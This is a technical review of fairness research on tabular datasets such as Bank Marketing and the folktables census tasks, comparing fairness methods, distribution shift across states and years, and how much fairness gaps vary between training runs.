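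The survey reports a demographic parity difference of 1.5 points and calls it the worst of its 15 results, but its table shows gaps of more than 30 points for a Dutch census dataset and for COMPAS. The 1.5 points are also hard to reconcile with the survey's error rates. If "protected" means unmarried, as in the survey's description of the groups, those rates imply that the model flags 3.4% of the unmarried and 3.7% of the married, a gap of 0.2 points. If the two labels are swapped, they imply 4.3% for the unmarried and 2.9% for the married, a gap of 1.4 points. The labels are probably swapped, which would mean that the model favours the unmarried, as expected from their higher base rate.

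The 2-point gap in true positive rates has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it could be due to chance even with a test set of this size.

Better models gain more. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses the newer file, where "no" to everyone is right 88.7% of the time, and compares models by accuracy and by their demographic parity gap between married and unmarried clients:

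| Model | Accuracy | Gain over "no" to everyone | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to everyone | 88.7% | | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 91.10% | 2.4 points | 1.77 points |
| Gradient boosting | 91.90% | 3.2 points | 2.52 points |
| A variant of gradient boosting | 91.44% | 2.7 points | 1.43 points |

Logistic regression is 2.5 points more accurate here than in the survey, a larger gap than between any two trained models in the table. The gap comes from the file and how the columns were prepared, not from the type of model. The choice of dataset version can also change which fairness method performs best.

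The gaps in the last column are small. A perfect model would flag 14.1% of unmarried and 10.1% of married clients in the older file, a gap of 4 points, so a model with a gap of 2.5 points is closer to parity than the clients' real answers are. Accuracy is a weak measure of progress on data this unbalanced, and a study is more informative if it also reports the share of buyers found in each group.

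### Is a call from the bank a benefit?

The client decides whether to buy a term deposit. The bank decides only whom to call and what interest rate to offer, and a client it never calls may still be able to ask for the same product at a branch. AIF360 nevertheless marks "yes" as the favourable label, as if the deposit were a loan that the bank grants.

The predictions would affect clients by determining whom the bank calls. Moro and colleagues calculated that if the bank had to halve its calls, their model would let it reach about 79% of the buyers, compared with 50% if it chose clients at random. The clients ranked in the lower half would not be called, which is a small loss for those who would have bought a good deposit and a gain for those who find sales calls a nuisance. Moro and colleagues count less intrusion and stress for clients among the advantages of their system.

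A false negative is then a missed offer, and a false positive is an unwanted call. Which is worse depends on the deposit. Missing the call costs the client money if the deposit pays more than competitors' deposits do, but the call may do harm if the deposit pays less or the client will soon need the savings. Neither public version of the data includes the rate the bank offered, although the 2014 study used the difference between that rate and the national average as a feature.

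Older clients accept at a high rate. They may have more savings and prefer a safe return, or they may find it harder to refuse a persuasive agent. Calling them more often is good service if the first explanation is right, but takes advantage of them if the second is. The label doesn't distinguish between the two, since it is "yes" either way.

Demographic parity is difficult to defend here. At the older file's proportions, 1,000 clients would include 602 married people, 61 of whom would accept, and 398 unmarried people, 56 of whom would accept. A bank that could identify the buyers perfectly would call only those 117 people. To call the same share of each group, it would have to call about 24 married people who will refuse or skip about 16 unmarried people who would have accepted. Equal opportunity fits better because it requires that buyers have the same chance of a call whatever their marital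 status, but it only makes sense if clients benefit from being called.

### Does the dataset show discrimination?

Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which columns depend directly on which others, and found that the label depends on the outcome of the previous campaign, the month and the duration of the call. They concluded that age and marital status have no effect on it. By contrast, O'Neill and Costello list Bank Marketing among three datasets with "documented evidence of disparate treatment across sensitive attributes".

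The survey's conclusion is too strong if it means that the groups behave alike, because the base rates by marital status in its own tables differ by 4 percentage points. The missing arrow in the network means only that marital status adds little once the month, the duration and the earlier outcome are included. Duration is a poor column to hold fixed, since it is partly a result of the client's interest. If unmarried clients are more interested and therefore talk for longer, the difference will appear in the network as an effect of duration. The method also penalises complicated networks, and only 4.4% of clients are outside the 25-to-60 age group, so an arrow from age may not have improved the fit enough to offset the penalty.

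O'Neill and Costello's statement is weaker still. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute, and the bank called everyone on its database. The data show a difference in how clients answered. For Bank Marketing, O'Neill and Costello cite two papers by Zafar and colleagues, who used the data to test fair classifiers and did not investigate the bank. A classifier trained on these rows can make unequal predictions, but those are evidence about the classifier, not the bank. The bank could still have treated clients unequally in ways that the columns do not record, for example by offering them different rates.

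*fairret* chooses sensitive attributes more carefully. It includes age and marital status but leaves out education because a bank might have a legitimate reason to distinguish clients by schooling.

### Balancing marital status in clusters

Fairness researchers also use the dataset to study clustering, which does not involve the label. Clustering algorithms group similar records, and fair clustering adds the condition that each cluster should contain a similar mix of people, here by marital status.

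*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (2018) clustered 1,000 clients by age, balance and call duration. An ordinary algorithm chose centres to minimise the total distance between clients and their nearest centre. When it formed 12 clusters, three contained only married or only unmarried people. The fair version kept married and unmarried clients mixed, but clients were further from their centres on average.

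Researchers measure the mix of groups in each cluster by balance, the size of the smallest group divided by that of the largest. The highest balance that every cluster can reach at once is that of the whole dataset. *Fair Model-based Clustering* (2026) gives this limit as 0.65 for married and unmarried clients, and 0.185 for the three marital statuses, because few clients are divorced or widowed. Scores from the two settings are not comparable, since 0.18 is nearly perfect with three statuses but poor with two groups.

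Papers use different versions of this dataset, too. *Variational Fair Clustering* (2019) removes clients of unknown marital status, which leaves 41,108 clients in three groups, and notes that earlier work used about 4,500 rows and two groups. *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* also builds a 40,004-row version without divorced or widowed clients, because one of the methods it compares can handle only two groups.

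## Testing models across US states and years

Bank Marketing covers one bank and about two and a half years, and most other fairness datasets are just as narrow. According to Le Quy and colleagues, the German credit table dates from 1973 to 1975, the Dutch census table from 2001 and a Taiwanese file of credit card clients from 2005. A researcher with one such file cannot tell whether a result would hold elsewhere or later. Researchers can test this with the census tasks, because folktables defines each task the same way for every state and year. *ShapShift* (2026), a study of why a model's predictions change from one population to another, counts 32,385 possible pairs among the 255 state-year tables for a single task.

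### One method, different states

Ding and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on each state's 2018 ACSIncome data and measured the demographic parity difference between White and Black people. They then applied learning fair representations (LFR), the reductions method and threshold adjustment, each set to achieve demographic parity.

LFR cut the gap by 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others, including Hawaii. Threshold adjustment reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others.

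Part of this variation would appear even if a method worked equally well everywhere. Suppose a model flags 35% of White workers and 15% of Black workers. One way to close the gap is to flag another 20% of all Black workers. If 5% of a state's workers are Black, this changes 1% of all predictions and can lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. If 30% are Black, it changes 6% of predictions and can lower accuracy by several points.

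Ding and colleagues used one set of LFR weights throughout, as in their income cut-off experiment. Here the weights came from a tutorial on UCI Adult and may not suit every state.

Chance also strongly affects results in states with few Black residents. In Maine, one of the nine states that Ding and colleagues plot, ACSIncome has about 7,000 rows, so a 20% test set has about 1,400 people, roughly 20 of them Black. A selection rate calculated from 20 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with equal opportunity, none of the three methods made a visible difference in Maine.

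### Moving a model to another state

In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues trained models on California, Texas, Indiana and New York and tested each one on the other states. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap between White and Black people could rise or fall in a new state. Threshold adjustment did not prevent these changes, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in the state it was trained on could violate it in another. Results were similar for equal opportunity and for the other census tasks.

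The obvious explanation is that states differ in their racial mix, but that alone cannot change a demographic parity gap. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the formula. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the selection rates of two groups and $\pi$ the share of people in group 1. The overall selection rate is

$$P(\pi) = r_0 + \pi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

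If the two groups' rates are 80% and 40%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1, but the gap stays at 40 points. So if a model has no gap in California and a clear one in Texas, White or Black workers must differ between the two states in their schooling, occupations, hours or other features.

Taturyan and colleagues tested this on ACSIncome by training on California and predicting for 11 other states, which are between 68% and 95% White. They allowed each method a gap of about 1 point. Models made fair by a training constraint or by post-processing predicted high incomes less often in states with a larger White share. By the formula, if only the racial mix changes, a 1-point gap can shift the rate of high-income predictions by at most 1 point, so any larger shift must come from other differences between the states.

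Their own method also ties the overall selection rate to a fixed target, and stayed closest to that target in all 11 states. Whether a fixed target is desirable depends on the use. The share of people with high incomes varies by state, so a model that flags the same share everywhere will be wrong about some people.

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied why accuracy falls when a model trained on one state, city or year is used on another. They distinguish changes in the mix of people, such as a state having more farmers, from changes in the relation between features and label, such as a teacher of the same age and schooling having a different chance of earning more than $50,000. They examined 169 pairs of states, cities or years with large drops in accuracy, and in most of them the relation had changed.

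In the clearest case, a model trained on California data lost 10.3 points of accuracy when tested on Puerto Rico. The largest differences were among college-educated people in business and education jobs. Wang and colleagues suspected that language was the cause, since Puerto Rico is mostly Spanish-speaking and these jobs depend on communication. The American Community Survey asks how well people speak English, but ACSIncome leaves that column out. Adding it reduced the loss to 2.1 points. The same column did not help a California model tested on South Dakota.

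They also compared 22 algorithms, including the reductions method and threshold adjustment with sex as the sensitive attribute. When applied outside the setting they were trained in, the fairness methods were no more accurate than the plain model they started from. This extends Ding and colleagues' warning about accuracy to more methods, but the comparison did not test whether a parity guarantee still holds there.

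*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) finds that features are about a hundred times more likely than the income label to shift between states. This is compatible with the emphasis on a changed relation between features and income. A feature can be distributed differently in two states without making the model any worse, and Wang and colleagues concentrated on pairs where the model got much worse.

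State policy can change the relation between people's features and the outcome a model predicts, as in ACSPublicCoverage, the folktables task of predicting which people on low incomes have public health insurance. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on California and tested them on eight states. Three standard fairness methods gave results very close to the plain model's in every state. The study's own method had the best equal opportunity ratio in all eight, but it predicted poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage rates are much lower. These three states had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to most poor adults. A person whom California would insure may therefore have no public coverage in Texas, and the person's features don't reveal the difference.

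Corrections for such shifts help only partly. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tested statistical methods for carrying an estimate from one state's income data to another. Improved versions of these methods reduced the errors, but their confidence intervals still missed the true value too often for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) transferred pretrained models between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Retraining a small part of each model raised accuracy for the worst-off group on average.

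### Changes from 2014 to 2018

Results changed less across years than across states. Ding and colleagues trained a national ACSIncome model on 2014 data and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the demographic parity difference between White and Black people stayed almost constant. The same was true after applying each of the three fairness methods, so a model that satisfied demographic parity in 2014 still did in 2018. The pattern also held for equal opportunity and for the other four tasks.

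Demographic parity is this stable partly because it depends only on the model's predictions, and a fixed model makes the same predictions about people with the same features. If the features of the workforce barely change in four years, the gap barely changes either. Meanwhile, as wages rise past the fixed $50,000 cut-off, some of the model's "no" predictions become wrong. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* found that within a state the label was far more likely than any feature to shift over time, which fits this account.

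Equal opportunity needs another explanation because it uses the labels. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses a case where each group's base rate $p$ changes but the features of its positives and negatives do not. True and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalized odds still does. The selection rate, however, is

$$p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

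and it moves with $p$. In the invented example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, suppose the men's base rate rises from 40% to 50%. The gap in true positive rates stays at 15 points, but the demographic parity difference grows from 20 points to about 26.

The census data may not match either case exactly. Base rates change little over four years, so both gaps can look constant. There was also no recession between 2014 and 2018, so the finding may not hold for a period when one group loses jobs or income faster than another.

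A different kind of test supports the contrast between place and time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) trained models on California's 2014 data and compared how much each feature contributed to their predictions on that data and on every state's 2018 data. It then trained a second classifier to tell the two sets of contributions apart, which is harder the more alike they are. California's 2018 data was closest to the training data. On the employment task, most states were hard to tell from the training data, with an AUC below 0.60 (0.5 is guessing), but Puerto Rico was easier to distinguish.

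### One national model or 51 local ones

A researcher with national data can train one model and apply a fairness method once, or do both separately in each state. Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches on ACSIncome, adding up the state results to get national figures. They measured the racial gap as the selection rate of White people minus that of Black people.

| | Accuracy, national | Gap, national | Accuracy, state by state | Gap, state by state |
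|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Threshold adjustment | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Working state by state raised accuracy with both methods, but the model without any fairness method also gained 1.1 points, about as much as the one with threshold adjustment. Threshold adjustment lowers accuracy by 2.5 points nationally and 2.6 state by state, so the gain comes from the local models rather than from applying the adjustment locally. A likely reason is that ACSIncome has no column for the state where a person lives, and a local model learns that state's pay levels from its training data.

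LFR does work better locally. It removes 2.9 points of the gap state by state, compared with 1.1 points nationally, but it still leaves most of the gap and loses more accuracy than threshold adjustment.

The −0.6 in the last row means that the models selected Black people slightly more often than White people, and its margin of error of 0.3 points excludes zero. A model can select both groups at equal rates within every state and still select them at different rates nationally. For example, a model might select 40% of both groups in one state and 20% of both in another. If half of the White people but only 30% of the Black people live in the first state, the national rates are 30% for White people and 26% for Black people. A national gap of zero can also result from opposite gaps in different states that cancel out.

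Ding and colleagues conclude that a study must specify where it intervenes, and they found little guidance on how to choose. A lender with one policy for the whole country might reasonably check national rates, while a state agency would want parity among its own residents.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) divides the income data by Census Bureau region and sets the income cut-off at $56,000, so its results are not directly comparable with those by state. *When the Server Steps In* (2026) treats the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 parties in federated learning, in which each party keeps its own records and shares only what is needed to train a common model.

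*FedCF* (Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the records local, and divides the census tasks by state or larger region, with race as the sensitive attribute. It gives each person a set of possible labels, which can be "yes", "no" or both, and limits how much groups differ in how often the set contains the right label. To be useful, the method needs at least $2K/c$ people for each combination of group and favourable label, where $K$ is the number of parties and $c$ is the largest gap allowed. With 51 parties and a 10-point limit, that is 1,020 people nationwide for each combination, which even a small racial group may reach. But the guarantee is for a person drawn from all the parties together, so the gap in any one state can still be larger than the limit.

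### Why more data did not close the gap

A common remedy for unequal error rates is to collect more, and more recent, data. Ding and colleagues tested this for income prediction by comparing a gradient boosting model trained on their reconstruction of the 1994 UCI Adult data with one trained on the 2018 ACSIncome data.

| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
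| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The model found more of the high earners in both groups in 2018, but the gap between the groups did not shrink.

More data can greatly reduce errors in face recognition. Ding and colleagues cite IBM, which reported a tenfold drop in errors for darker-skinned women after retraining its system on a more diverse set of photographs. A clear photograph contains enough information to get the answer right, so with enough examples the error rate for every group can approach zero. Income prediction is different because ten census columns do not determine a person's income. Two people who match on all ten, including age, schooling, occupation and hours, can have incomes on opposite sides of $50,000, and even the best possible model has to be wrong about one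 of them.

These unavoidable errors affect groups unequally when base rates differ. Suppose there are only two kinds of job, and 60% of people in the first earn more than $50,000, against 30% in the second, regardless of race. The most accurate rule predicts "yes" for everyone in the first kind and "no" for everyone in the second. If 500 of 1,000 White workers have the first kind of job, 450 are high earners and the rule correctly identifies 300 of them, or 67%. If 300 of 1,000 Black workers have it, 390 are high earners and the rule correctly identifies 180, or 46%. More data would make the estimates of the 60% and 30% rates more precise but would not close this gap.

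The comparison between 1994 and 2018 is weaker evidence than this argument because the two datasets differ in more than size. They also come from different surveys, have different features and differ in how high $50,000 stood in the income distribution, so we cannot isolate the effect of size.

The 1994 gap of 11.5 points is also imprecise. If the test set had 30% of the rows, about a tenth of them for Black people, and 12% of those people earned more than $50,000, the true positive rate for Black people is calculated from about 170 people, and the gap has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The 3-point increase could be chance, and the data show only that a dataset 32 times as large did not produce a clearly smaller gap.

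Adding training data from a different place can increase a model's error. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) predicted the logarithm of income in Texas from California data and gradually added records from Puerto Rico. The error fell at first, but as the share of Puerto Rican records grew, it rose again for two of the three weighting methods compared, including the one that weighted every row equally.

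## Comparing fairness methods on the census tasks

Ding and colleagues ended their paper by conjecturing that no method for reaching demographic parity or equal error rates could beat threshold adjustment on any of their five census tasks, provided that the adjustment starts from the best known model without a fairness constraint. If they are right, the more elaborate methods proposed in many papers offer no better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on this kind of data.

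### Why threshold adjustment might be unbeatable

The ideal score for a person is the true share of people with the same column values whose label is "yes". In ACSIncome, the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000, this score might be 0.6 for married 45-year-old men with a certain degree, occupation and number of weekly working hours. Even a predictor that uses the ideal score makes some errors. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any predictor can reach from the given columns.

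Suppose a lender has ideal scores and wants to flag exactly 200 women. Each woman it flags adds her score to the expected number of true positives, and one minus her score to the expected number of false positives. Replacing a woman who scores 0.4 with one who scores 0.6 therefore adds 0.2 expected true positives and removes 0.2 expected false positives. The best choice is always the 200 women with the highest scores, which amounts to a cut-off, and the same is true for men. Demographic parity only restricts how many people the lender flags in each group, so the best rule that satisfies it uses one cut-off per group. Equalized odds restricts two error rates at once, and the best rule may have to choose at random between cut-offs for some people, but it still needs only the ideal score and the group.

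Real models only estimate the ideal score. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if the estimated scores have a small squared error compared with the ideal ones, threshold adjustment comes close to the best possible fair rule. Ding and colleagues also assume that, on their data, a well-tuned ensemble of decision trees has an error rate near the Bayes error. They present this as a belief and leave open how close the models are, since nobody can observe the Bayes error of a census table.

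The assumption does not quite match the theorem. A model's error rate at a cut-off of 0.5 depends only on whether each score is on the right side of 0.5, but the theorem requires the scores themselves to be accurate, including those around 0.35, where the adjusted cut-off for one group may lie. A model could classify well at 0.5 and still rank people badly at lower scores.

The argument also fails for weak models. In 2017 Blake Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases in which threshold adjustment is not optimal. In an invented example of how this can happen, half of the men and half of the women are truly positive, and a very simple model can use only one column. Column 1 is right for 95% of men and 55% of women, and column 2 is right for 70% of both, with errors spread evenly over positives and negatives. Without a fairness constraint the model uses column 1, which is right 75% of the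 time. Adjusting its thresholds to satisfy equalized odds then lowers accuracy for men to the women's 55%. A method that considers fairness during training would use column 2 and reach 70%. A tree ensemble can use column 1 for men and column 2 for women, so threshold adjustment would give it at least 70% as well.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt tested the part of the conjecture that concerns equal error rates. They argue that earlier comparisons put threshold adjustment at a disadvantage. Researchers usually applied it until the gap in error rates was exactly zero, while the competing methods left a gap of a few points, which lowers accuracy less. The competing methods also often had a better underlying model, so their advantage may have come from that model rather than from the fairness method.

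To deal with the unequal gaps, Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of threshold adjustment that accepts any tolerance $r$. For a model $f$, the adjusted version $\pi_r(f)$ has the most accurate cut-offs for which every pair of groups $a$ and $b$ satisfies

$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y) \right| \le r$$

The left-hand side is the larger of the two equalized odds gaps. Moving a group's cut-off traces a curve of possible pairs of true and false positive rates. The algorithm picks one point on or below each group's curve to minimize the total number of errors, with no two points differing by more than $r$ in either rate. This is a linear program, which standard software usually solves in seconds. A small tolerance can also remove the need for random decisions, and 5 points is enough in Cruz and Hardt's illustration.

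To deal with the different underlying models, they introduced unprocessing, which is threshold adjustment with no limit on the gap, or $\pi_\infty(f)$. It takes a model that a fairness method has already changed and finds the cut-offs that would make it as accurate as possible if nobody cared about fairness. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models of many kinds on the training data.
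2. Unprocess each of them on the validation data and record its accuracy.
3. Select the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Adjust the cut-offs of this one model for $r = 0$, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, again on the validation data.
5. On the test data, compare the adjusted versions of this model with all 1,000 original models.

The invented test set of 1,000 men (400 truly positive) and 1,000 women (250 truly positive) shows why step 2 matters. Model A is the plain model from that example, and Model B comes from a fairness method.

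| | Men flagged: truly positive / other | Women flagged: truly positive / other | Accuracy | Larger error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as trained | 300 / 100 | 150 / 50 | 82.5% | 15 points |
| B as trained | 280 / 90 | 175 / 120 | 79.8% | 1 point |
| B after unprocessing | 280 / 90 | 130 / 45 | 81.3% | 18 points |
| A with a lower cut-off for women | 300 / 100 | 185 / 120 | 80.8% | 1 point |

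As trained, A is more accurate and B is fairer, so neither is clearly better. Unprocessing raises B's cut-off for women and increases its accuracy to 81.3%, still below A's 82.5%, so B's scores are worse than A's. A can also match the small gap B had as trained if its cut-off for women is lowered, and it is then a percentage point more accurate than B was. If unprocessing had increased B's accuracy to 83%, the researcher should have concluded that the fairness method found better scores and adjusted B's cut-offs instead.

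Unprocessing barely changes a model that had no fairness constraint in the first place. Such models tend to produce scores that are calibrated within groups. If a false positive costs $c_{FP}$ and a false negative costs $c_{FN}$, flagging a person with score $s$ has an expected cost of $(1-s)\,c_{FP}$ and not flagging them costs $s\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$s \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

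This formula does not include group membership. When the only aim is accuracy, both costs are equal and the best cut-off is 0.5 for everyone.

### What 11,000 models showed

Cruz and Hardt combined four kinds of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Two of the methods, learning fair representations and the correlation remover, change the data. The correlation remover removes from each feature whatever a linear formula can predict from the sensitive attribute. The other three methods change the training. They are the reductions method, grid search (a simpler relative of the reductions method) and FairGBM. Including the models trained without a fairness method, this gave 20 combinations. Cruz and Hardt trained each combination with 50 random choices of settings, for a total of 1,000 models per scenario.

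Ten of the 11 scenarios used the five folktables tasks, each once with four racial groups and once with only White and Black people. The last used MEPS, a US survey of medical spending with 49,075 rows, where the task is to predict who uses medical services at least ten times a year.

In every scenario, adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate model matched or beat all 1,000 original models at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the methods that do not adjust cut-offs, the reductions method and FairGBM did best. Learning fair representations could make the gap small, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

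The model with the best scores always used gradient boosting, but it was a plain one on only two of the five census tasks with four racial groups, ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage. On ACSTravelTime and ACSEmployment, which predicts who is at work, the best model was trained on data prepared by the correlation remover, and on ACSMobility it came from grid search. Taken literally, the conjecture is about the best model trained without a fairness constraint. On these three tasks, a researcher who had trained only such models would have started from slightly worse scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computing may give some fairness methods an advantage, since grid search trains many models to produce one. Luck may also play a part, because when many models are almost equally accurate, small differences on the validation data decide which comes first. Whatever the reason, the fairness methods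 helped by improving the scores, and adjusting the cut-offs was still the best way to close the gap.

The two-group scenarios were much easier. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points among four racial groups but only 16 points between White and Black people. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the gap between White and Black people was below 1 point without any intervention, and Chung also found similar error rates for the two groups in Missouri. Cruz and Hardt advise against testing fairness methods on these two tasks with only two racial groups, because there is almost no gap to reduce.

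The test did not cover demographic parity, which the conjecture also includes, or groups defined by attributes other than race or ethnicity.

### FairGBM: building fairness into the trees

Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) took a different view a year earlier in *FairGBM*, although André Cruz is the first author of both papers. They wrote that post-processing can be highly sub-optimal and needs the sensitive attribute whenever the model makes a decision. They instead changed gradient boosting itself.

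FairGBM adds a penalty for differences in error rates between groups. An error rate changes in jumps as predictions flip, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and FairGBM replaces it with a smooth proxy during training. For a person whose true label is positive and whose raw score is $f(x)$, with a cut-off of zero, the proxy for a missed positive is $\log(1+e^{-f(x)})$, which shrinks steadily as the score rises. After each tree, the algorithm checks the real error rates and increases the penalty if the gap is still larger than allowed. FairGBM trains a single model this way, whereas the reductions method trains a new one in every round.

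Cruz and colleagues tested it on the five census tasks, with sex as the sensitive attribute and equal opportunity as the goal. They sampled up to 100 settings for each method and kept the model with the best weighted average of accuracy (75%) and fairness (25%). The fairness score is 100% when the model misses truly positive men and women equally often, and it appears to be the lower miss rate divided by the higher one.

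| | ACSIncome: accuracy | ACSIncome: fairness | ACSEmployment: accuracy | ACSEmployment: fairness | Training time on ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient boosting | 81.1% | 74.6% | 82.2% | 91.1% | 4.6 hours |
| Reductions method | 81.6% | 93.8% | 83.0% | 88.4% | 99.4 hours |
| Grid search | 81.8% | 65.8% | 83.1% | 74.7% | 43.8 hours |
| FairGBM | 81.7% | 99.3% | 83.1% | 99.4% | 9.9 hours |

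FairGBM almost eliminated the gap on both tasks and took about twice as long to train as the plain model. Grid search left a larger gap than no intervention, as did the reductions method on ACSEmployment. On the other three tasks, FairGBM tied for first with one or both of these methods.

The study has no threshold adjustment to compare with, so it cannot show that FairGBM beats it. It also has the problem that unprocessing addresses. When accuracy counted for 95% of the choice, plain gradient boosting was slightly ahead on ACSIncome, with 82.0% against 81.8%, but it was behind FairGBM on all the other tasks:

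| | Plain gradient boosting | FairGBM | Best model in Cruz and Hardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSEmployment | 82.3% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 79.3% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| ACSMobility | 76.2% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| ACSTravelTime | 66.6% | 67.2% | 71.3% |

A fairness constraint rules out some models, so with unlimited data and perfect training it could not raise accuracy. The plain models could therefore probably have been better. On ACSTravelTime, Cruz and Hardt's best model is 4 points more accurate than FairGBM, a much larger gap than the differences between the methods in either study. The last column is only a rough comparison, because the two papers chose settings differently and Cruz and Hardt kept only four racial groups. Still, it suggests that improving the underlying model can matter more than the choice of fairness method.

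### ABCFair: changing the groups and the output

In ABCFair, Defrance and colleagues object to searching for one best method per dataset. They argue that the ranking of methods depends on the stage at which one can intervene, how the groups are formed, the fairness criterion, and whether the model must output yes-or-no decisions or scores. They compared ten methods, all built on neural networks, under combinations of these choices and averaged the results over five random seeds with different splits. The only post-processing method was threshold adjustment, as implemented by Cruz and Hardt.

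The comparison uses three definitions of groups. The binary version has two groups. The intersectional version treats every combination of attributes, such as older Black women, as its own group. The parallel version checks each attribute separately and reports the worst result. The violation is the largest relative distance between a group's rate and the overall rate. For example, if a model flags 30% of everybody and 24% of the group farthest from that rate, the violation is 0.20.

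They discuss in detail the results for ACSPublicCoverage, with sex, age and race as the attributes. This table shows each method's best accuracy on yes-or-no decisions in the parallel version, with the demographic parity violation kept below a limit. The model without any fairness method has an accuracy of 78.8%.

| Limit on the violation | Threshold adjustment | Reductions method | The other eight methods |
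|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 77.5% | 49.6% | None met the limit |
| 0.30 | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met the limit |
| 0.50 | 78.9% | 72.3% | Seven met it, at 78.6% to 78.9% |

Threshold adjustment met the strictest limit with a loss of 1.3 points. This supports the conjecture for demographic parity, several attributes at once and neural networks as the underlying model, none of which Cruz and Hardt tested.

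The order reverses when the methods are compared on scores. Defrance and colleagues measured performance on scores by AUC. The plain model reached 81.2%, and a method from the *fairret* framework matched it at every fairness limit. Threshold adjustment reached only 68% to 70%, even where the limit was so loose that the plain model nearly met it.

The loss has little to do with fairness. Threshold adjustment returns a yes or a no, which sorts people into only two levels, and the AUC of such an answer is

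$$\frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

A rule that finds half of the positives and flags 11% of the negatives has an AUC of 69.5%, however good the underlying scores are. The result still matters for applications in which an official sees the score and makes the decision. Group cut-offs do not make the scores comparable across groups, so these applications need a different method.

Two of the three studies tried changing the data, and it was the weakest approach in both, as it was for Ding and colleagues. Threshold adjustment did best wherever researchers included it and judged yes-or-no decisions. The studies disagree most about the reductions method. It was among the best training methods with gradient boosting, but in ABCFair it never exceeded 72.3% accuracy on a task where the constant predictor reaches 70.2%. Such low accuracy even at loose fairness limits suggests a poor underlying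 model or an unsuitable setup. Unprocessing its predictions would have helped show whether the problem was the fairness method or the underlying scores, but unprocessing needs scores and the method returns only yes-or-no answers.

### How much the gap changes between training runs

For neural networks, a method's fairness gap is not a stable property, though all of these comparisons rely on it being one. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* trained the same small network 50 times on ACSIncome and ACSEmployment for California in 2018, with the same split and settings. It measured the gap as the average odds difference between men and women, using the absolute values of both parts. The gap varied widely between runs, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, varied much less. Every run used the same test set, so this variation is in addition to the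 sampling error from a limited number of test rows.

Such runs differ in the network's random starting weights and in the order of the rows, which is reshuffled in each epoch (one pass through the training data). The researchers varied one while holding the other fixed, tracked the gap over 200 epochs, and calculated the correlation between the gaps of different runs. A correlation of 1 means that the gaps rise and fall in step.

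| | Same order of rows, different starting weights | Same starting weights, different order of rows |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The order of the rows therefore causes almost all of the variation, and the most recent rows have the strongest effect. After one more epoch in the same order, 1,000 saved versions of the network from different runs all had nearly the same gap. Longer training does not help, since the gap was still jumping after 3,000 epochs.

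The gap varies much more than overall performance because some groups are small. In ACSIncome, women who earn more than $50,000 are the smallest of the four combinations of sex and label, and the network's predictions for them changed almost twice as often as for any other combination. A few changed predictions hardly affect overall performance, but they noticeably change the women's true positive rate.

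This makes it easy to produce a misleading result, by accident or on purpose. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the last rows of a single epoch contained equal numbers of women with "yes" and "no" labels, the gap shrank to a level comparable with that of established fairness methods. A ratio of one to three widened the gap, even for models that used a fairness method. If a paper reports only one run per method, its ranking may therefore reflect the order of the rows rather than differences between the methods. The spread over the epochs of one run was nearly the same as the spread over 200 separate runs, so anyone who trains a network can report this variation without extra training.

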